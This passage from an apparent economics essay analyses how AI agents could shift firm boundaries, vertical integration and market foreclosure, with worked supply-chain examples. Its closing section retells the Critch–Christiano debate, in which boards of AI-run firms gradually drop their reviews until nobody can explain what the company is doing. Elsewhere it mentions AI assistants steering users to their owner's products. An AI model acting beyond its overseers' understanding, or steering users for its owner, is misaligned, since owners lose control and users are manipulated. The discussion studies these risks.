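The model has a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom works with one asset. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a chain of cafés. In the washing-machine supply chain, the assembler can be the headquarters, with one manager at a motor factory and the other at a pump factory. First, the three agree on who will own the factories. Then each makes investments that no contract can specify, such as the time the motor manager spends working out how to make a quieter motor. Finally, they produce and bargain over the proceeds.

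Each party's share depends on what the others could do without it. The model sets that share using the Shapley value, a standard rule that pays each party the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every possible order of joining. The three parties can join in six orders, and the managers can't work with each other unless headquarters is there too. So when the motor manager joins, she works alone in three of the orders, only with headquarters in one, and with both of the others in two. Her reward for extra effort is half of what the effort adds when she works alone, plus a sixth of what it adds when she works only with headquarters, plus a third of what it adds when all three work together.

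Two numbers describe the technology. Local autonomy, α, is the value her effort could produce with her factory alone, as a share of what it could produce if she and headquarters ran that factory together. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the value of her effort rises when headquarters directs both factories instead of only hers.

Suppose an extra day's work on the motor adds £60 when she and headquarters have only the motor factory. If α is 0.2, it adds £12 when she works alone. As the factory's owner, she gets a sixth of £60 and half of £12, or £16. If the assembler owns both factories, she can earn nothing alone, but a day's work with headquarters now adds λ × £60, and her sixth of that is λ × £10. So she has more reason to work on the motor as an employee if λ is above 1.6. For any α, the condition is

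λ > 1 + 3α

Her reward when everyone takes part is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Headquarters always has more reason to invest if it owns the factories. So when the condition holds, all three invest more under central ownership, and the business produces more. Central ownership can also be better when the condition fails, if headquarters' investments matter enough.

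In Grossman and Hart's account of ownership, a manager who gives up her factory has less reason to look for improvements. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, she may gain more from belonging to a well-coordinated group than she loses by giving up her independence. This depends on λ and α, which they don't estimate.

### How much one headquarters can handle

In a larger version of the model there are N factories, and headquarters can process information about only K of them. It gets the coordination gain only from those K. The managers of the others would give up their independence for nothing, so central ownership needs a larger gain to be worthwhile. If the factories are alike, it is certain to win when

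λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten factories and α still at 0.2, the second part of the formula is about 1.24. The threshold then depends on how many factories headquarters can process.

| Factories headquarters can process | λ must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.44 |
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will raise K, because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up whatever else it needs in a database. If the coordination gain is 1.5, going from eight factories to ten is enough to meet the condition.

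But the model only compares owning all ten factories with owning none. An assembler that could coordinate five would presumably buy five. The model also applies the same λ whether headquarters coordinates a factory with one other or with nine, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption. A real assembler might gain a lot from designing the motor and the drum together, and almost nothing from coordinating either with the cardboard box. It would then have a reason to own a few closely related suppliers and buy from the rest, however much information its headquarters could process.

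### Knowledge that can't be moved

The result reverses if the managers' knowledge can't be transferred. Suppose only the motor manager can keep the winding machines running, and she can't explain how she does it. The pump factory depends on its manager in the same way. If the assembler owns both factories and works with the motor manager alone, the pump factory is useless without its manager, so the value stays at £60. The motor manager's sixth is £10, compared with the £16 she would get as an owner. Headquarters has the same reason to invest in both cases. The managers should therefore own the factories, however large λ is. Coordination is still valuable when all three work together, but it doesn't require central ownership.

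AI could change this by turning know-how into something a company can store and copy. A model trained on sound recordings and repair logs might learn to recognise a winding machine that is about to fail. The assembler could then own the knowledge along with the factory, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α would apply again. Knowledge can also move from the assembler to independent suppliers. For instance, if the assembler's demand forecasts become easy to share, an independent motor maker could plan production almost as well as an in-house division. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but still expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot.

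Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss limits. Models learn from records, so they are weakest on rare faults. Some decisions have to be made faster than a signal can get to headquarters and back. They expect such exceptions to cover less and less of the economy if AI keeps improving.

A bigger question is whether contracts will stay incomplete, because the argument depends on investments that a contract can't specify. If agents could write and enforce a contract for the work on quieter motors, it would matter much less who owned the factory. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig doubt that agents could do this, because more capable machines would also create more situations that nobody had foreseen.

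### Firms that spread across industries

A firm can also grow by making more of the same product or by entering new industries, and Hadfield and Koh discuss both. They think large firms will benefit more from the data their agents generate than firms have benefited from data so far. Additional data eventually stops improving a company's forecasts by much, but agents may keep improving with more data than any person could learn from, and the company can copy each improvement to all of them. Agents that are good at one kind of work may also be good at another, which would make it easier to enter a new industry.

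In *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) modelled how firms might spread in this way. Each firm in the model has some scarce capabilities, such as winding motors or running a delivery network, which determine how well it competes in each market. Firms can merge, split up or acquire capabilities that no firm is using. Chen and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm in arrangements where no such move would be profitable. Both limits rise abruptly as markets come to value more of the same capabilities.

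A gradual change could have a sudden effect. Suppose washing machines and electric bicycles both need good motors, and electric bicycles and power tools both need good batteries. These shared needs connect the three markets in a short chain. A few more shared needs could join this chain to several others. A firm that could profitably expand along a short chain might then expand across much of the economy.

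In Hadfield and Koh's summary, the sudden shift also depends on a fall in the cost of managing different capabilities together. Koh worked on both papers, but the abstract of the 2023 paper mentions only the overlap between markets, so the model is weaker support for the idea that cheaper management alone would be enough to cause the shift. The model was also developed before AI agents were in use, to explain internet conglomerates that grew through acquisitions. A firm can also be broad without being vertically integrated. For example, it could make motors for forty products and still buy all its copper.

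### Two falling costs

These models mostly describe how AI could make large organisations work better. Agents also make it easier to find suppliers and to combine what they sell. A rule from Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, covers both sides. They wrote it for companies choosing between their own lawyers and a law firm, but it works for motors too. Suppose a company needs q units a year and can buy them for p each. Making them costs c each, plus a fixed amount F every year for the necessary knowledge, oversight and coordination. If p is higher than c, making is cheaper when

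q > F / (p − c)

AI can lower F and c, which favours making. It can also lower p, because suppliers use AI too, which favours buying. We therefore need to know how far each cost will fall before we can use the formula to predict which way the boundary of the firm will move.

In this invented example, the assembler needs 100,000 motors a year. It can buy them for £60 each, including the cost of dealing with the supplier, or make them for £50 each plus £1.5 million a year. AI cuts the cost of making them to £48 each plus £900,000 a year. In the last row, the supplier also uses AI and lowers its price to £54.

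| | Cost of buying | Cost of making | Making is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £6.0 million | £6.5 million | 150,000 motors |
| Only the assembler uses AI | £6.0 million | £5.7 million | 75,000 motors |
| Both use AI | £5.4 million | £5.7 million | 150,000 motors |

Buying starts out £500,000 cheaper, so AI changes the decision only if it cuts the cost of making by at least £500,000 more than it cuts the cost of buying. When both companies use AI, making becomes £800,000 cheaper and buying £600,000 cheaper. The difference is only £200,000, so the assembler keeps buying, even though AI has helped its own factory more than it has helped the supplier.

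But a supplier may not pass on its savings. Zhang and colleagues show that a premium supplier can have reason to raise its prices when cheaper rivals improve. The customers who care most about price leave, and the rest are less likely to object to higher prices. An assembler that needed unusual motors could be among the remaining customers and pay more than before. It would then have a stronger reason to make its own motors.

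### What could tip the balance

Companies usually have more reason to own a supplier when the work involves secret data. If an outside firm designs the motor, the assembler has to show it the plans for the next washing machine, and those plans may reach a competitor. But *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, raises the possibility that AI could make any company's secrets easy to discover, in which case keeping work in-house would no longer protect them and companies would have less to lose by outsourcing. That seems more likely for a design that a rival can work out by taking the product apart than for thirty years of private records on why motors fail.

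Specialised assets also favour ownership. An agent can find twelve motor makers in seconds, but an assembler that has designed its drum around one maker's motor still depends on that maker. AI would help more if it led to factories that could switch cheaply between motor designs, because the assembler could then change suppliers. Cheap expertise also doesn't provide a factory or a sales network. Hydari and Muzaffar give the example of the CT scanner, which EMI developed. Companies such as GE and Siemens were better placed to build the business because they could manufacture scanners on a large scale, sell them to hospitals and service them.

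Rapid change can favour either owning a supplier or buying from one. An assembler that often changes its designs can tell its own factory to make a different motor without renegotiating. But if the technology changes quickly, a specialist can keep up more cheaply. *The Headless Firm* (2026) gives the example of a legal research agent whose supplier spreads the cost of following new regulations over hundreds of clients. A firm with its own agent would pay the whole cost, and would pay again in every other field it entered. If it cost £500,000 a year to keep a motor-design agent up to date, a supplier with 100 customers would need only £5,000 from each. *The Headless Firm* also argues that customers can drop a bad outside agent at once, while politics and past spending make a bad internal team harder to drop. An AI-run firm might have less trouble with internal politics, since agents don't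 need to have careers to protect.

An assembler that made its own motors with rented AI agents would exchange its dependence on the motor maker for dependence on an AI company. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) looks at a similar case, companies that use AI to write their own software. This is now much cheaper, especially for simple tools and for custom programs that set a company apart from its rivals. The company owns the code, but it depends on an outside AI supplier to produce and maintain it.

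A very rich company can try to avoid this. According to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis is reportedly spending about $500 million on AI that it will own. The project includes 180 technologists trained on how 250 of the firm's lawyers work. An assembler with sales of £50 million a year couldn't afford a similar project. If good AI is expensive to own and risky to rent, the largest firms will find it easiest to bring work in-house.

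### Evidence from before AI agents

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their prediction mainly with American data on earlier information technology. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used its own computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Retailers with a single shop made about half of retail sales in 1977 and a third in 2007.

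Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to roll-ups, in which an investor buys many small businesses of the same kind, such as car washes or opticians, and combines them. Purchases that added to a business the investor already owned rose from 43 per cent of private-equity buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 per cent in 2020. Other studies they cite found that firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, more in sales than in staff.

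This evidence fits the prediction that better information leads to more central control. But nearly all of it predates AI agents, and other things changed too, such as the cost of borrowing. More importantly, most of it concerns firms that expanded across many locations, such as a company that buys forty car washes, and very little concerns firms that bought their suppliers. Walmart took decisions away from its store managers, but it continued to negotiate with outside manufacturers and gave them live sales data. Better information let it coordinate its supply chain without owning much of it.

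A more useful measure of vertical integration is the share of a firm's sales revenue that it doesn't spend on outside supplies. Suppose the assembler sells a washing machine for £300 and buys £180 of parts, so it adds 40 per cent of the value itself. If it starts making the £60 motor from £20 of copper and steel, its share rises to 53 per cent. Market concentration figures would not show this change.

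### Evidence since ChatGPT

Zhang and colleagues looked directly at whether American companies now do legal work themselves that they used to buy. The proportion of privately employed lawyers who worked outside the legal industry, mostly for companies that would otherwise hire law firms, rose from 22.8 per cent in 2010 to 28.7 per cent in 2019, and was 29.0 per cent in 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and two years later there was no clear shift towards in-house lawyers. Industries that adopted AI faster didn't hire relatively more in-house lawyers, either. These figures could miss part of the change, because a company's existing lawyers may use AI to take over outside work without any new hires.

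Some work did move from one supplier to another. In 2025 the 100 largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13 per cent, while billable hours rose by only 0.1 per cent at the 50 of them with available data. Hours at midsize firms, which charge much less, rose by about 5 per cent in the second half of the year. This is roughly what the model of premium suppliers predicts, although clients were already moving routine work to cheaper firms long before ChatGPT.

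By contrast, individuals went to court without a lawyer more often. The share of federal civil cases in which somebody had no lawyer, excluding cases brought by prisoners, stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent for almost two decades, but reached 16.8 per cent by the 2025 financial year. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. But households didn't spend less on lawyers, so many of these people might not have hired one anyway. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI, but their figures on courts and employment come from government data.

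The evidence on whether larger firms use AI more is mixed. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that, among listed American companies, the top 5 per cent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than the others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. But among adopters, larger companies used it less per employee. The comparison leaves out small private firms and start-ups, which could differ. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that only 21 per cent of companies in the index had deeply integrated AI or used it to produce goods and services in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2022. It found little effect on productivity or investment so far.

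The best evidence that AI helps small firms comes from new businesses. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024. It divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and compared cells where somebody had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents each gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 per cent of all new firms in China. Other kinds of patents had almost no such effect, which makes it less likely that the cells gained firms simply because they were in innovative neighbourhoods.

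Small firms, which Cai and colleagues define as having less than 1 million yuan of registered capital, account for the whole increase in new firms. Fewer large firms started up, and new firms had smaller founding teams. A small firm usually has to buy most of what it needs, so this fits the view that AI makes markets easier to use. But the study counts registrations, not sales, so it doesn't show whether a few very large firms gained market share while thousands of tiny ones opened. The growth was also in sectors such as retail and online services, while slightly fewer firms started up in manufacturing, where our motor maker would be.

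The figures on in-house lawyers and new Chinese firms both end in 2024, when most businesses were using AI as a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may still need outside lawyers because AI can't yet do complicated legal work reliably. But AI is quickly becoming more reliable at it. On one test of such work, the best model met every requirement in about 7 per cent of tasks in May 2026 and 25 per cent in October.

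## When does owning the supply chain shut out rivals?

If AI leads firms to own more of their suppliers, households may pay less, because a combined firm adds one markup instead of two. But a firm that owns a supplier can also keep rivals from buying there, or make them pay more. *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) recounts how economists worried about such exclusion in the 1950s, largely dismissed the worry in the 1960s and 1970s, and later worked out when it is justified.

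### Two markups or one

Suppose households buy Q thousand washing machines when the price in pounds is P = 100 − Q. These prices are unrealistically low to keep the arithmetic simple. Each machine needs one motor, which costs £20 to make, and there are no other costs. One company makes all the motors and another assembles all the machines.

If the motor maker charges £w for a motor, the assembler maximises its profit by selling (100 − w)/2 thousand machines. The motor maker's profit is therefore (w − 20)(100 − w)/2 thousand pounds, which is highest when w is 60. The assembler treats that £60 as its cost and adds its own markup. A single firm that owned both stages would count only the £20 it costs to make a motor.

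| | Two separate monopolists | One integrated firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a washing machine | £80 | £60 |
| Machines sold | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Total profit | £1.2 million | £1.6 million |
| Consumer surplus | £200,000 | £800,000 |

Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for their machines minus what they did pay. Economists call the problem in the first column double marginalisation. The merger helps both the owners and the households, even though the integrated firm is still a monopolist.

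The two companies could get the same result with a better contract. If the motor maker sold motors at £20 each and charged a fixed fee of £1 million, the assembler would sell 40,000 machines at £60 and keep £600,000. Both companies would earn more. But to set the fee, the motor maker has to know how many machines the assembler can sell, and the assembler has a reason to understate the number. Double markups are therefore most likely where one side knows much more than the other. If AI agents make such contracts easier to write, merging will bring less of this benefit.

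### The single monopoly profit

Economists of the Chicago School argued that a company with a monopoly on one stage of a supply chain gains no extra market power by taking over the next. Suppose many equally efficient assemblers compete until none makes a profit. The motor maker charges them £60 per motor, they add nothing to the price, and households buy 40,000 machines at £60. The motor maker already earns the full £1.6 million profit. If it bought every assembler, its best price would still be £60 and its profit would be the same. If it buys them anyway, it presumably expects to cut costs.

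The argument assumes, among other things, that buyers can't use less of the monopolist's product. Every washing machine needs a motor, but a factory that rents AI agents can hire more people or use a cheaper model when the price of agents rises. An AI company that owned the factory could stop that substitution. This would save money because the factory would no longer avoid agents that are cheap to run, but prices could rise or fall.

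The argument also holds only if the monopolist can charge what it likes. If a regulator caps the price of motors, the motor maker can collect the rest of its monopoly profit only by owning the assemblers. The argument also leaves out future competition. An assembler that does well today might start making motors in five years, and the motor maker could prevent this by refusing to sell it motors now.

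The most influential objection concerns secret deals. Hart and Tirole's *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990) showed that a monopolist may be unable to earn its monopoly profit because its customers don't trust it. Suppose a motor maker negotiates privately with each of only two assemblers. It could try to sell each of them 20,000 motors for £1.2 million, the revenue from 20,000 machines at £60 each. But once the first assembler has signed, the motor maker can secretly sell the second one 30,000. The price of a machine then falls to £50. The second assembler takes in £1.5 million, so it can pay £300,000 more for 10,000 extra motors that cost £200,000 to make. The first assembler takes in only £1 million and loses £200,000.

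The first assembler can foresee this, so it refuses the original deal. In the model, both assemblers will trust only deals that give each of them about 26,700 motors. Machines then sell for £46.67, and the motor maker can collect at most £1.42 million. But if the motor maker buys one assembler, a secret sale to the other would hurt its own business. It therefore stops supplying the other assembler, raises the price of machines to £60 and earns £1.6 million. Households pay £13.33 more per machine because the merger gives the motor maker a reason to keep its promise.

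Riordan describes an experiment by Martin, Norman and Snyder (2001) in which people played a version of this game. Sellers who negotiated in private did find it hard to limit their sales, and integrated sellers earned more. But buyers often rejected offers that left them very little, so sellers couldn't take the whole profit, which the theory assumes they can.

An exclusive contract could have much the same effect as the merger if the first assembler could check where every motor went. Hart and Tirole thought such checking would usually be too difficult. AI agents that tracked every delivery might make it practical, which would let a motor maker shut out an assembler without owning any downstream firm.

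### Charging a rival more

A firm that owns a supplier doesn't have to refuse outright to sell to a rival. Suppose one of the two assemblers owns a motor factory and gets its motors for £20 each, while the other has to buy them. Each chooses how many machines to make, given what the other makes. An assembler that pays £c per motor while its competitor pays £r then sells (100 − 2c + r)/3 thousand machines.

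| Rival pays per motor | Owner's sales | Rival's sales | Price of a machine | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 26,667 | 26,667 | £46.67 | £711,000 |
| £25 | 28,333 | 23,333 | £48.33 | £919,000 |
| £40 | 33,333 | 13,333 | £53.33 | £1,378,000 |
| £60 | 40,000 | 0 | £60.00 | £1,600,000 |

The owner's profit includes what it earns on motors sold to the rival. At £40 the rival's output halves, and at £60 the rival sells nothing, although the owner still offers it motors.

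A second supplier protects the rival, as the £25 row shows. If another company offers motors at £25, the rival keeps 23,333 sales whatever the owner does. The owner also has reason to supply the rival, because it earns £919,000 by selling the motors at just under £25 and £803,000 if the other company gets the order.

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out its competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs is profitable immediately, even if the rival never closes, and doesn't require large cash reserves. For instance, a company might lobby for a product standard that it already meets and its rivals don't. Salop and Scheffman accepted in a footnote that a monopolist supplier has no need to squeeze its customers in the simple case the Chicago School described,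 but thought few industries were that simple.

Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) explained how an integrated firm can raise a rival's costs even when it sells the rival nothing. Suppose competition between two equally good motor makers has pushed the price of a motor down to £20. One of them then merges with an assembler and stops selling motors to anyone else. The other motor maker is now the independent assembler's only supplier, and with the figures above its most profitable price is £40. The independent assembler loses half its sales, and the integrated firm's profit rises from £711,000 to £1.11 million.

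Hart and Tirole, among others, doubted that the integrated firm would keep refusing to sell motors to rivals. When motors cost £40, it could offer them at £39 and make nearly £19 on each, while hardly affecting its washing machine sales. The other motor maker would then cut its price, and competition would soon bring the price back to £20. Riordan lists ways to make the refusal believable. The integrated firm might have a reputation to protect, or it could redesign its motors to fit only its own machines. An AI-run firm could also instruct its sales agents never to deal with rivals, but the other motor maker would have to believe that nobody would change the instruction.

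The independent assembler can also respond by buying the remaining motor maker. Both assemblers then get motors for £20 again, and the price returns to £46.67. Hart and Tirole call this bandwagoning. It could leave every firm in the industry vertically integrated and still competing.

A merger can drive a rival out of business and still leave households better off, so a rival's closure doesn't by itself show that the merger did harm. If a single independent motor maker openly charged both assemblers £60 per motor, each machine would cost £73.33. If it then bought one assembler and shut out the other, the price of a machine would fall to £60, because removing the double markup would lower the price by more than losing a competitor would raise it.

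### What happened when suppliers merged with customers

Crawford, Lee and colleagues measured both effects in American pay television in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (2018). Cable companies own some of the regional sports channels that their satellite competitors also want to show. Crawford and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2010 to estimate how viewers, channels and distributors behave, and then simulated what would happen if a distributor, usually a cable company, owned each of 26 channels.

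When rules guaranteed rivals access to the channel, ownership cut cable prices by an average of 1.2 per cent, or 67 cents a month, mainly by reducing double markups. Without the rules, the owner denied rivals the channel in 4 of the 26 cases, and in the other 22 rivals paid fees 18 per cent higher on average. The average household still gained about 38 cents a month from integration, but in the four markets where rivals lost the channel, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

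Cable companies that owned a regional sports channel tended to withhold it from satellite companies where their cable network could reach more than about 85 per cent of the region's households. A cable company with that much reach can sign up most of the sports fans who leave satellite. One that can reach only a third of those fans would lose the satellite companies' fees and win few new customers. The estimates leave out any effect on investment, though, and a satellite company that earns less each year may eventually compete less effectively.

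Boehm and Sonntag (2020), in *Vertical Integration and Foreclosure*, looked for exclusion across many industries, using records of who supplies whom among large firms. They found 206 cases in which a company's supplier merged with one of the company's competitors. The company and the supplier stopped trading in 105 of them, or 51 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent of such relationships in an ordinary year. Mergers that were rumoured or announced but not completed didn't have this effect, which makes it less likely that the relationships would have ended anyway.

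The companies also sold less after the merger, but the drop was smaller if they already had another supplier in the same industry. Relationships were less likely to break when the supplier had more competitors. This fits the £25 row of the table. However, some companies may have chosen to leave because they didn't want a competitor's subsidiary to see their orders. The data also don't include prices, so Boehm and Sonntag couldn't tell whether consumers lost out.

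A merger can also lead the merged firm to charge more for rivals' products that it sells. In 2009 and 2010, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought several of their American bottlers, some of which also bottled brands for a competitor, Dr Pepper Snapple. *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (Luco and Marshall, 2020) found that where Coca-Cola or PepsiCo had bought the bottler, prices of the owner's brands fell by 0.8 to 1.2 per cent and prices of the Dr Pepper Snapple brands rose by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. The bottlers now made more money on each bottle of Coke or Pepsi, so they had a reason to steer shoppers away from Dr Pepper. An AI-run retailer that bought a washing-machine assembler would have the same reason to raise the prices of other assemblers' machines.

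Vertical integration was benign in the American cement and concrete industries. Hortacsu and Syverson, in *Cementing Relationships*, followed plants in both industries over several decades. As local markets became more vertically integrated, prices fell, output rose, and new firms entered at the same rate as before. More productive companies were also more likely to integrate, so their competitors could easily have lost business after a merger even if no one denied them cement.

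These studies suggest that exclusion is a real risk when the supplier has few competitors and its new owner can win most of the customers that a rival loses. They don't support a general presumption for or against vertical mergers. Most of the price changes were only 1 or 2 per cent. All of the studies cover firms with human managers.

### Losing to a cheaper rival

People who expect AI-run firms to displace human-run ones usually imagine them winning on cost, but some of their scenarios also involve a firm that keeps inputs for itself. The two can look identical to the losing firm. Suppose the independent assembler's sales in the example fall from 26,667 machines to 23,333. It may now be paying £25 for a motor instead of £20, or it may still be paying £20 while agents have helped its competitor make motors for £10.

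| | Rival's sales | Price of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 26,667 | £46.67 |
| Rival's motors now cost £25 | 23,333 | £48.33 |
| Owner's motors now cost £10 | 23,333 | £43.33 |

The rival loses the same number of sales in both cases, but households pay £1.66 more when the rival's motors become more expensive and £3.34 less when its competitor becomes more efficient. An observer would need to know what happened to prices and whether the rival could still buy motors on its old terms to tell the two cases apart.

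In this example, a cost advantage hurts the rival less than a refusal to supply it. Even if the owner's motors cost nothing, the rival would still sell 20,000 machines. That result depends on each firm choosing a quantity and letting the price adjust. If households bought the cheaper of two identical machines, a firm with even a small cost advantage could take every sale. So Patel's conglomerate might drive out its rivals without withholding anything, but only if it stayed cheaper in every product and they couldn't rent similar agents.

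Buying a supplier can make production more efficient and shut out rivals at the same time. An AI-run washing machine assembler might buy the only good motor maker, improve its factory, and refuse to sell motors to anyone else. The price of washing machines could fall at first because the efficiency gain was large, but households would still pay more than if a rival assembler could buy the improved motors.

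### Which inputs could an AI-run firm withhold?

*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2007) calls an input that competitors need a bottleneck, and considers whether they can bypass it. An AI-run firm's competitors can do so if they find a good enough substitute at a price they can afford before they run out of money. Refusing to supply them is profitable only if the owner gains more from their lost sales than it gives up by not selling to them. A copper mine is not a bottleneck if buyers can get copper elsewhere at the world price. Frontier models, chips, power, land and data are harder to judge.

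**Frontier models.** Several companies can supply a model good enough to read invoices or compare quotes, but for designing motors, a model that is six months behind might be a serious handicap. A supplier can also shut out customers it competes with, without refusing to sell to them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to its model and competes with the buyers, and can give them slower service or shorter context windows. An AI assistant can also steer users to its owner's products.

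Suppose a competitor loses 1,000 customers because of slower service, and 600 of them move to the AI company's own product, where each brings in £50. The AI company gains £30,000. If the competitor responds by moving £10,000 worth of its work to another model, the AI company is still £20,000 better off. If it moves £40,000 worth, the AI company loses £10,000 overall. Besanson's model gives the same general result, with discrimination most attractive when the product depends heavily on the model and the AI company earns high margins on its own version, and least attractive when access fees are high and customers leave easily.

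Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that an application built around one AI model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. But many companies now use software that can route each task to any of several models, which Besanson expects to weaken the incentive to shut out rivals. Besanson's economic model includes only one AI supplier, so it probably overstates the danger where three or more compete. Besanson used it to compare companies and judged that conditions most favoured exclusion at Google and OpenAI. The risk of exclusion by Anthropic was higher in coding, where it competes with tools built on its own models. These rankings rest partly on judgement, and Besanson doesn't present them as measurements.

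A supplier could also reserve its best model for itself and a few partners. Besanson added this possibility after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Competition among ordinary models wouldn't remove such an advantage, because the excluded firms can't buy anything comparable. But Anthropic said it restricted the model because of its hacking ability, and by June it had released a model of the same class for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Two months is a short time for a motor maker to be without the best model, though the delay could matter much more if AI were improving very quickly.

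Owning the AI model has a drawback for the integrated firm too. In a theoretical model from *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a merger between an AI developer and a company that uses its AI model removes the licence fee, which encourages the company to put more work into adapting it. But the company can no longer switch when a newcomer offers an AI model that is cheaper to adapt. A motor factory owned by an AI company might be stuck with its parent's model while independent factories moved to a better one.

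Nvidia had an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). That figure is old and leaves out chips such as Google's, which aren't graphics processors. Amazon and Microsoft were also working on their own chips. A large AI company may therefore be able to bypass Nvidia in a few years, but a new one probably can't. However, a chip maker that sells to everyone has little reason to exclude anybody unless it also owns a business that competes with its customers.

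When chips are scarce, an AI company that owns a chip maker can shut out rivals just by serving itself first. Suppose the chip maker can produce 100,000 chips and two AI companies want 80,000 each. If it were independent, it might sell 50,000 to each. If one of them owns it, the owner takes 80,000 and the rival gets 20,000. Hart and Tirole call this motive for merging "scarce supplies". The rival may close, and its other suppliers may then close as well. With memory and chip packaging in short supply in late 2026, this seems a more immediate risk than an outright refusal to sell to rivals.

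A firm that is denied electricity can in principle get it elsewhere, but sometimes not in time. A factory that can't get a grid connection for four years could install its own generators, which would raise its costs but keep it open. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes allegations that in 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa signed contracts with electric utilities that barred them from supplying its rivals. Making aluminium takes so much electricity that a producer without a cheap supply could hardly compete.

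A firm can also raise the price of a scarce input by buying more than it needs. If a region has 100 megawatts to spare and an AI-run conglomerate reserves 90 for future factories, everyone else has to bid for the remaining 10. The conglomerate avoids most of the price rise if it generates its own power. Land in general is too plentiful for this to work, but sites with a large grid connection, a port or a good ore deposit are scarce enough. An expanding firm might reserve these sites because it intends to use them, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell this from an attempt to shut out rivals.

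**Data.** Private records, such as the motor maker's thirty years of failure data, may be the hardest input to replace. A competitor might still make them less valuable by running motors in a laboratory until they fail, or by using a model that learns from fewer examples. Sharing data doesn't use it up, so if an assembler buys the motor maker and stops it from sharing its records with other assemblers, the records are no more useful to the owner than before, but its rivals may have no other source. Korinek and Vipra describe a similar practice among technology companies, some of which train models on data from their own platforms while blocking the software that other developers use to collect it.

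### Building a factory instead of buying one

AI-run firms may prefer to grow internally rather than buy other companies, since they can copy their agents and trials so far have produced little evidence that agents can handle acquisitions. Internal growth usually makes exclusion less likely. If our assembler builds a motor factory, the independent motor maker can still sell to other assemblers, and may offer them a better price because it has lost a customer. Riordan presumes that new capacity raises no competition concerns because it normally expands the market. A new factory that takes the last grid connection in the region would be an exception.

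The independent motor maker may also close without the assembler's orders. Suppose it earns £10 on each of 50,000 motors a year and has fixed costs of £300,000, so its profit is £200,000. If the assembler used to buy half of those motors and now makes its own, the motor maker earns only £250,000 before fixed costs and loses £50,000 a year. It closes unless it can raise its prices or find new customers. The other assemblers can then buy only from their competitor, which can charge them £60. Hart and Tirole reach a similar result for mergers when suppliers have more capacity than buyers need.

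How long this lasts depends on how quickly another firm can start making motors. Even with cheap agents, a newcomer would need time to set up a factory, and the other assemblers would have to stay in business until its first motors arrived.

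## Would AI-run firms go on serving their owners and customers?

Suppose an AI-run washing-machine assembler has beaten its rivals, either by producing more cheaply or by keeping the best motors for itself. If its agents still work for its shareholders, at least the shareholders receive the profits, and courts and tax offices know whom to approach. In Critch's production web, the companies end up benefiting nobody. Critch and Christiano debated in 2021, in the comments under Critch's stories, whether this could happen if the companies' AI systems were well aligned, meaning that they behaved much as their developers or users intended.

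### Would a loyal firm stop paying its owners?

Christiano first asked why a company whose software served its shareholders would have the goal Critch had given it, which was roughly to maximise production. Such a company would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and reinvest heavily, but it would do this to pay its owners more later. Christiano asked at what point it would become unable to pay them.

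Christiano also asked why an AI chief executive would not warn the board. In Critch's stories, board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people, but a loyal executive could explain it to them. If food and oxygen ran short, a loyal AI system would presumably work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories.

Critch replied that by then the board would have given up the meetings where this conversation could happen. At first the AI executive checks its plans with the board. The board notices that these checks slow the company down, and tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the checks, but the boards fail to reach an agreement to do so, partly because of competition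 law.

At the assembler, the board might start by reviewing every supply contract on Mondays. A rival's agents sign contracts in seconds, so to keep up, the board starts reviewing only contracts above £1 million, and later reads only a quarterly summary. Each change is a reasonable response to the rival, but after five years nobody on the board can explain why the company is buying farmland.

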